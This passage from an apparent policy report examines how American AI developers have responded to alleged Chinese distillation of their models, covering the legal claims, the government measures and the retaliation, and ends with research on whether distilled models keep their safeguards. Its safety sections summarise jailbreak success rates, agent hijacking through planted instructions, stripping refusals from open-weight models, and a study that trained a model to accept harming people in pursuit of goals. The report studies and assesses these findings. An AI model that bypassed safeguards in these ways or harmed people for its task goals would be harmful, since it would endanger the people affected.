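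| Computer fraud | The rival entered a computer system, or part of one, that was closed to it |

In each case the developer would also have to prove who was behind the accounts. A judge would expect to see the logs and payment records that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept private.

### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers by contract to train competing models on their models' answers. But in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these terms.

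They accept that the terms normally bind someone who clicks to accept them, as new Claude customers must. But a contract doesn't bind anyone else. SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, made no promise to Anthropic about those records. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller agreed to the terms, but the Chinese laboratory may not have. Anthropic could argue that the two worked together to break the contract, but it would need evidence of what the laboratory knew.

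A second difficulty is that federal copyright law overrides state laws that create similar rights, and contract law is state law. If Congress has left some material free to copy, a company may be unable to forbid copying it in its terms of service. Courts disagree about how far this principle goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that copyright law did not override a contract, because a contract binds only the two sides while a copyright binds everyone.

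In 2022 another appeals court took a stricter view, rejecting a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same, because the developer is trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, used similar reasoning to reject X's claims against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from X.

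Competition law could also create problems for developers. A company can usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with customers who promise not to compete. The bars based on location and ownership are outright refusals to deal, so they may be legally safer than the ban on training competing models.

Even if Anthropic won a lawsuit, it would struggle to calculate its loss. Anthropic earns revenue from a distiller that pays for Claude's answers, so its loss would be the sales it later missed because distillation had improved the rival's model. Nobody outside the rival company knows how good that model would have been without distillation.

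### Copyright

Copyright is probably the weakest of the four claims. American law requires a human author, and no employee of Anthropic writes Claude's answers. OpenAI also assigns whatever rights it might have to the user, and Anthropic does the same for users who comply with its terms. A distiller who breaks those terms would not receive the rights, but that matters only if Anthropic had any to assign.

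In January 2025, the US Copyright Office rejected the argument that America needed new rules to counter foreign distillation, according to the law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

A developer may hold a copyright in the software that runs its model, but a distiller never receives that software. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two video game cases in which courts let companies take apart Sega's and Sony's software to learn how it worked. The comparison assumes that the distiller had lawful access to the model, which Anthropic denies.

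### Trade secrets

A trade secret must be secret, but anyone with an account can see Claude's ordinary answers. Trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers whether the scale of the collection could support a claim despite these obstacles. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court let a trade-secret claim go ahead over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, although anyone could request a single quote. But that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software code, and Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation would very probably fail.

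Some lawyers suggest a broader theory, described on Mondaq, that the trade secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent billions of dollars to produce and offers only through controlled access. But a distiller gets only samples of what the model can do, and customers of many products learn from such samples without stealing anything.

Anthropic could make a stronger trade-secret claim over Claude's hidden reasoning than over its ordinary answers, because it encrypts the reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the analysis would change if distillers were obtaining full, non-public chains of thought, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that several Chinese laboratories had made Claude write out its hidden reasoning. A Chinese developer could reply that Anthropic's protection was too weak to count as reasonable, since a cleverly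 worded request could defeat it.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is America's main law against hacking. For years many courts applied it to people who used a website in ways its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database. The Court held that he hadn't broken the Act, because he was entitled to use that part of the database and his motive didn't matter.

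By the same reasoning, a customer who opens a Claude account and trains a competing model on the answers has misused the account but hasn't broken into anything. Henderson and Lemley would usually say the same about someone who words a request cleverly to get an answer the developer wanted to block.

Sokhansanj thinks the Act could still apply when a developer cuts off a distiller who then returns under a false identity. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to obtain protected records.

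Stolen API keys, which Anthropic says resellers often use, fit that case well. An account opened under an invented name fits less well, because Anthropic gave the customer access, although it was deceived about the customer's identity. A laboratory that bought access from a reseller could also say it didn't know the keys were stolen. Prosecutors might therefore have a stronger case against the resellers than against the laboratories that allegedly used the answers.

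A private company suing under the Act must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigating 25,000 false accounts would probably cost well over that.

None of these claims would be easy to enforce in China. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, said it would be "very challenging" for an American court to deal with conduct that mostly happens abroad. A court could put more pressure on Alibaba, which does business in the United States, than on a company whose staff and property are all in Hangzhou.

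### Why the companies went to lawmakers

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had gone to court to enforce terms like these. Anthropic announced no lawsuit when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). By early December, no American developer appeared to have sued a Chinese one over distillation. There may have been a private arbitration, since Anthropic's commercial terms provide for one, but no developer has mentioned it.

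A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for them to sue over it. This is a good explanation for the lack of copyright and trade-secret cases, but a less convincing one for the lack of computer-fraud cases, because a claim based on stolen keys doesn't depend on what the user did with the model's answers.

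Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason: a developer could be worse off after winning. American developers collect text from websites whose terms may forbid it. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly, website owners could use the ruling against OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley point out that Google has not sued the companies that reportedly collect YouTube videos against its terms, perhaps for the same reason.

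A lawsuit would also let the Chinese company's lawyers request internal records, which could include attribution methods that Anthropic wants to keep secret and evidence of how American developers use each other's models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

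The government can act on less evidence than a court would need. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy. It would not have to decide who owns Claude's answers. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, argues that the published accounts of distillation already meet the "reasonable cause" standard.

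### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. After Anthropic's February accusations, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

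Some copyright owners who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, and the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Gizmodo covered a new lawsuit by publishers in June, on the day the press reported Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. The publishers complained that "not a cent" of the industry's gains had gone to them.

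Anthropic says it objects to the false accounts and breaches of its terms, not to distillation itself. Developers defend their own training as fair use, the rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for some purposes.

The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic tests this distinction. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had also decided the Bright Data case, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. He therefore faulted Anthropic for how it obtained the books. Anthropic now makes the same complaint about how the Chinese laboratories obtained their training material, so its own conduct was wrong by the standard it applies to them.

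The American side's case isn't clearly stronger on payment either. Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, so at least some were willing to pay, though other accounts used stolen cards or keys. Authors received nothing for the pirated copies of their work until they sued.

*The Case for Imposing Costs* gives a better reason for treating the two differently, which is that book authors can sue an American developer in an American court. They sued Anthropic, and it paid. Anthropic has no comparably easy way to collect money from DeepSeek. But the book authors also had a stronger legal claim, because they owned the copyrights in their books, while Anthropic probably has none in Claude's answers.

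The article adds that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced abilities away from the Chinese military, regardless of how American developers behaved. This argument can justify government action whether or not distillation is unfair, but it depends on how much the military gains from distillation.

Henderson and Lemley would apply the same rule to AI developers and to those who distil their models. They call it an "uncomfortable asymmetry" for developers to use the world's data freely while controlling what others do with their models' output. A consistent rule might allow companies to train on material they obtained honestly and punish fraud and piracy by anyone. Under that rule, Anthropic could still complain about false accounts, but not about an honest customer who trained a competing model.

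### The government's steps from April to July 2026

The House of Representatives acted first, with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was introduced on 15 April and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models and the networks that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.

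The Commerce Department and other agencies would then vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may export to them. The president could also freeze the companies' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. The government would have to study what role distillation played in each company's development, which the public evidence doesn't show. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate when the committee approved it, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

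On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on defences. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memorandum named no company, Defense One (2026) reported.

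On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, partly to warn them about the risks of using models distilled from American ones. Its cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Collins in *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The department also sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

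In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called the promised measures reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories. He compared them to America's ineffective responses to twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He noted that Kratsios had not mentioned limits on chip sales, and suggested that the government wanted to avoid a quarrel before President Trump met President Xi in May.

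The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one paragraph deals with protecting American models, including from "malicious distillation attacks". It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies. The partners could share intelligence, test defences together and vet employees, but the paragraph sets no penalty for distillers.

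In July, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it was theft, AsiaOne reported, citing a US official. They made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese offer may mean little in practice. American law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft, and the compliance specialist quoted by Caixin says Chinese law doesn't clearly define distillation. Chinese officials could therefore keep their word without acting against anyone. The two governments might agree more easily on stolen API keys and payment cards, because they can punish that kind of fraud without deciding who owns a model's answers.

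### The threat of sanctions and the industry's letter

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and American officials soon accused the company of copying American models. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese developers that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Axios reported that he wrote on X that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft.

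Three days after Bessent's first remark, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang published a letter also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary ways of developing models with unauthorised collection of data. They argued that developers everywhere use distillation to test and improve models, and that it continues an open-source tradition going back to the 1980s. They wanted the government to counter unlawful extraction with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions, according to Caixin Global.

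The signatories have commercial reasons for this view. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models, and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation throughout training. Microsoft has interests on both sides because it has invested in OpenAI.

The House bill is narrower than the rules the signatories fear. It targets foreign companies and suppliers of fraudulent accounts, so an American start-up that distilled its own model would not be a target. Its sanctions could still hurt American businesses. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that a full ban on dealing with a Chinese laboratory would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on the laboratory's open-weight models. Cloud companies would also have to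 check their customers more carefully.

Sokhansanj is also concerned that if the government classed distillation itself as trade-secret theft, American developers might later use the same definition to sue smaller domestic competitors. He would rather the government prosecute the fraud used to get access.

China's commerce ministry answered Bessent on 27 July by accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures if sanctions followed, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice widespread in both countries, according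 to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown.

The ministry repeated its threat after the joint agency advisory in September. It said the American allegations lacked a legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. The weaknesses in the legal case against distillation itself give this objection some force, but it has much less force where someone used stolen credentials.

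### Have sanctions followed?

The United States doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation or put one on the Entity List for it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but the Commerce Department put it there for helping to modernise the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026, the listing didn't prevent it.

The government came close to adding DeepSeek to the list, but TechRadar reported in June that the White House had held back to avoid raising tensions with China. A listing could also have angered American companies that use DeepSeek's models for their low price. China could have retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

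Washington instead announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia on 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that Trump and Xi were both due to attend. These could slow Chinese developers more than a ban on false accounts would. Moonshot AI usually puts out a major release about every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But limiting a whole country's chip supply also affects developers that nobody has accused of distillation, and gives the accused companies little reason to stop.

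## Do models trained on a rival's answers lose its safeguards?

American developers and officials also object to distillation on safety grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that a model trained on Claude's answers gains Claude's abilities but is "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. A government could then use the model for hacking or surveillance. Publishing the model's weights would spread its abilities beyond any one government's control. Anthropic published no safety tests of the accused companies' models with this argument.

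The White House memorandum of April 2026 also warns that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. That warning is about political slant. Most of the relevant experiments instead test Anthropic's claim, which is about help with serious harm.

### What a student can copy

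Developers train some safeguards into a closed model and run others as separate classifiers on their own servers. A distiller can't copy the classifiers by collecting the model's answers, so it would have to build its own.

A student model can learn a rival's trained refusals, but only if its training examples include them. Suppose a distiller sends Claude a million programming and maths problems and Claude refuses one in a thousand. The distiller probably deletes those 1,000 refusals because they don't contain solutions. The student then trains on 999,000 helpful answers and no refusals.

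The student may still refuse harmful requests, because it starts as the distiller's own model and may already have had safety training. The distiller could also deliberately prompt the teacher for refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, to train students that learned to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. In its February account of the Chinese campaigns, Anthropic mentions no attempt to collect refusals.

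### Experiments on refusals

The experiment closest to the alleged campaigns trained a student model using only a teacher model's text. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the harmless answers. This cost about $12. They then tested the models on 50 harmful medical prompts, such as requests for a fake prescription. The student gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of the prompts, compared with 66 per cent for the teacher and 46 per cent for Llama before training.

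The student clearly became less safe, but the experiment doesn't show that copying was the cause. The teacher was a poor example, since it failed two thirds of the tests itself. With only 50 prompts, each percentage could be wrong by 10 points or more. Most importantly, Jahan and Sun did not train a second copy of Llama on medical answers from another source for comparison. This matters because any further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training material is harmless.

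*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training three small models that already refused most harmful requests. One copy of each model learned only from the answers in a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, while another also learned from a larger model of the same family. The table shows how many harmful requests each copy then fulfilled on HarmBench, a common safety test.

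| Student | Before training | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Qwen, ordinary training did as much damage as distillation. For Llama, ordinary training accounts for about 10 of the 28 points, and the teacher accounts for the rest. Gemma did much worse on another safety test after either method, and slightly worse after ordinary training than after distillation. The damage also depended on formatting, since distillation left Qwen's HarmBench score almost unchanged when the researchers removed the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's. The student models were also trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word, which a customer of Claude's API can't get, so the figures may not apply to the Chinese campaigns.

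Training on harmless answers doesn't always weaken refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained copies of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on up to 1,000 harmless answers from the original models. The Llama 2 copy gave unsafe answers to 2 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 1 for the original, and the Qwen2.5 copy gave 6, compared with 4. This may be because each copy started out identical to the original, so training on the original's answers changed it little.

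The researchers then weakened the teachers by suppressing an internal signal linked to refusing, and again collected only harmless answers. The most heavily altered Qwen teacher failed 92 of the 100 prompts, and its student failed 60. A Llama teacher that failed 45 produced a student that failed 5, but one that failed 97 produced a student that failed 33. In these tests, students stayed safe when their teachers were safe, but not when their teachers were badly compromised.

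Training a model on a teacher's safe answers may not make it safe if the data also includes the teacher's reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that student models trained on safe answers from DeepSeek's R1 remained easy to misuse. The reasoning behind those answers often showed risky habits, such as not noticing that a request was dangerous. Removing every example with such a habit would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that one model distilled from R1 sometimes decided in the first sentence of its reasoning whether to refuse. The paper suggests that imitation may teach a student to write what looks like deliberation but doesn't guide its decision.

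Some protections can get worse while others improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models agreed with stereotypes about twice as often as ordinary ones on neutral prompts, but leaked private information less.

### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that its training examples don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a student on the output after deleting everything except the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said the cat.

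This raised the possibility that a model's caution, or its flaws, could pass through answers about programming. But Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both start with weights w, and a small change d turns the base model into the teacher. If the matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by

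step = s × JᵀJd

where s is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = s × |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student in the teacher's direction, and its other traits can come along. If the two models have different bases, their weights don't correspond and the argument no longer works.

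Later experiments mostly confirm this limit, although it isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between Qwen and the American model OLMo in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two students on a million number lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The student with the same base named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The other, a Llama model, went from never naming the cat to naming it in a few per cent.

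Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on very small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different designs, only 14 per cent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

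Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training only a small add-on. But Tang, Anand and Paulo observed it after training all the weights of one small model.

The accused Chinese developers have their own base models, so they should inherit little from Claude this way. But ordinary text can pass on more than lists of numbers can. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such harm. Both versions then answered the same science questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train three smaller models with different bases.

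The researchers then tested the smaller models in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its task and people's safety. IBM's Granite avoided harm in 52 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher, but in only 28 per cent after learning from the other teacher. About 2 per cent of the tokens accounted for much of the difference, and many were ordinary words such as "how". When the researchers left these tokens out of Granite's training, the gap shrank by 59 per cent.

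This result weakens Anthropic's argument a little, because a model trained on Claude's science or programming answers might pick up some of Claude's caution. But the effect was much weaker when a Mistral model was the teacher, and the students showed no consistent difference on two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests. Models refuse rarely and only in response to particular requests, and such behaviour seems to transfer poorly through text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's text inherited little of its hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared, while students trained on its output probabilities could inherit much more.

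### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given.

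CAISI is not a neutral party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat in the department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

The tests also put Chinese models at a disadvantage. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's service. The results therefore leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds. In a later test of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American models' outside classifiers switched on. A model trained on another model's answers couldn't have copied those classifiers, so the test can't show whether distillation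 removed trained refusals. The comparison is still fair for a buyer who plans to run the Chinese model without filters.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused during 10 longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 public methods for hijacking agents worked on it.

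CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results can't be used to compare American and Chinese safeguards.

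In September, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.AI's next model 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Because Anthropic competes with Z.AI, an independent repeat of this test would be useful.

Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, assessed models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its measure of safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Google fell short, as did the Chinese developers. By May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving.

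In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom tested six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1 and compared them with Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. On multiple-choice questions about risky content in Chinese, four of the distilled models did worse than their counterparts, by up to 10 points, and two did better, by up to 7. Refusal rates differed by less than 5 points in every pair, and four of the six distilled models gave fewer harmful answers than their counterparts.

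These results don't suggest that distillation destroys safeguards, but the comparison is flawed. The researchers compared the students with models that Alibaba and Meta had tuned to follow instructions, but DeepSeek had built five of the six students from models without that tuning. For those five, the differences don't show how the model changed during distillation.

### Did distillation cause the weaknesses?

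Developers decide how much safety training to add after distillation, and that training can make a large difference, so weak safeguards in a Chinese model don't show that distillation removed them. The China Unicom researchers trained R1 and its six student models on about 50,000 more safety and reasoning examples. Refusal rates rose by 18 points on average, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. Tang and Yen also made their student models more cautious with later safety training, though those trained on the harm-accepting model's answers remained less cautious than the others.

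Chinese rules influence these choices too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires or encourages, including content labels and incident reports. The rules also require models to respect the Communist Party's political limits. That requirement is a simpler explanation than distillation for CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did.

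The timing also fits distillation poorly in at least one case. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the only campaign for which Anthropic has given Z.AI's totals took place in June and July. That campaign can explain little about GLM-5.2's safeguards, although Z.AI may have collected answers earlier.

Anyone with the right skills can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost for Z.AI's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. This supports Anthropic's warning about published weights, but the warning applies equally to a Chinese model that learned nothing from Claude and to the models OpenAI publishes.

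Anthropic's stronger argument is that if a developer is going to publish a weakly protected model anyway, any ability it gains from Claude makes that model more dangerous. This holds whether or not distillation destroys safeguards. The size of the risk depends on which abilities the developer gains. Kimi K3, which the American agencies say learned from Claude Fable 5, never took full control of the target program in 41 tests, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came closer two months later, and Anthropic says that model can build complete attacks on its own, but nobody has shown how much of that skill came from American models.

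Researchers could isolate the effect of distillation by starting with three copies of the same base model. They would train one on Claude's answers to harmless programming questions, train another on the base model developer's own answers to the same questions, and skip this step for the third. They would then give all three the same safety training, testing each copy without outside filters before and after. If the copy trained on Claude's answers refused less often than the other two, those answers would be the likely cause. If the two copies trained on programming answers became equally unsafe, the cause would be further training in general.

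Such a test would need more prompts than many of these studies used. Researchers would have to give each copy about 350 harmful requests to reliably detect a rise in unsafe answers from 30 to 40 per cent. Anthropic is well placed to run the test, because it has already trained student models on Claude's reasoning to measure how much programming skill they gain. It could test the same models for safety and publish the results.

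## What has this done to trust between the companies?

A competitor's safety warning is useful only if the company receiving it believes it. Suppose an engineer at Alibaba tells Anthropic that a certain kind of request makes both companies' models reveal private data. Anthropic would want to know whether Alibaba is honest and keeps its agreements, whether its engineers tested the problem properly, and whether it has a harmful purpose, such as delaying Claude's next release. Anthropic could trust Alibaba's competence and still doubt its integrity or intentions.

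### Word, competence and intentions

The bars and accusations affect trust in different ways on each side.

| Action | What it suggests about Chinese companies | What it gives them reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing users in China | Little about any particular company | That American suppliers are dependable |
| Ownership rule | Their government could make them do harm | American companies' intentions |
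| Closing state-linked accounts | Some Chinese users mean harm | That American companies keep requests private |
| Accusing companies of unauthorised distillation | They break agreements and need a rival's help | The accusers' honesty and intentions |
| Reporting weak safeguards | They are careless or lack skill | The testers' fairness |

The ownership rule is mainly about intentions. Anthropic claims that Beijing could force the staff of a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore to cooperate, not that they lie or do poor work. The firm can do little to ease this concern, because years of good behaviour would not change who owns it.

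Accusing a company of unauthorised distillation mainly calls into question whether it is honest and keeps its agreements, because the alleged conduct involves false identities and broken terms. The accusation is also insulting to the company's engineers if it implies that they could not have built a good model themselves. The company could recover by keeping its agreements and letting outsiders inspect its training data.

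The restrictions can also make non-Chinese customers doubt that they can depend on American suppliers. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong bankers from Claude in April and June 2026, based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Lo predicts that if foreigners can't use the best American models, most will switch to cheaper Chinese ones that are "good enough". The bankers' loss of access isn't evidence that they have switched.

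### How Chinese companies and officials answered

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February 2026 accusations. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state-run Global Times, which would have welcomed a denial. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature*'s referees is more specific than any official reply, but it concerns OpenAI's models, not Claude.

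A company facing possible sanctions may stay silent on its lawyers' advice, so its silence is not an admission. But it leaves American developers with no account of events to compare with their own logs.

Chinese officials have answered instead. The embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander" and said that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Neither reply addressed particular accounts or dates. By treating accusations against companies as attacks on the country, officials may have strengthened the American suspicion that the companies and the state act together.

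China's Commerce Ministry made a more specific argument in July, in the statement that CSET translated. It said the accusers had ignored how soon Chinese models come out after American ones, which would leave little time for copying. The dates for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, allegedly trained partly on Claude Fable 5, lend this some support. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before K3 came out, and Moonshot had even less time because it had to finish training before the release. Copying in that time would still be possible, given how little computing fine-tuning takes and how fast large campaigns collect answers.

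Both Chinese officials and researchers outside China doubted the K3 accusation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that the researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some praised the model's technical innovations.

Despite its anger, the ministry ended its July statement by asking Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI. In September it called distillation a "neutral" technique and repeated its threat of countermeasures.

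Chinese news outlets criticized Anthropic more personally. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that many of them called the February accusations "thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its models on data it took from the internet without permission. The technology site 36Kr called the announcement a lobbying document.

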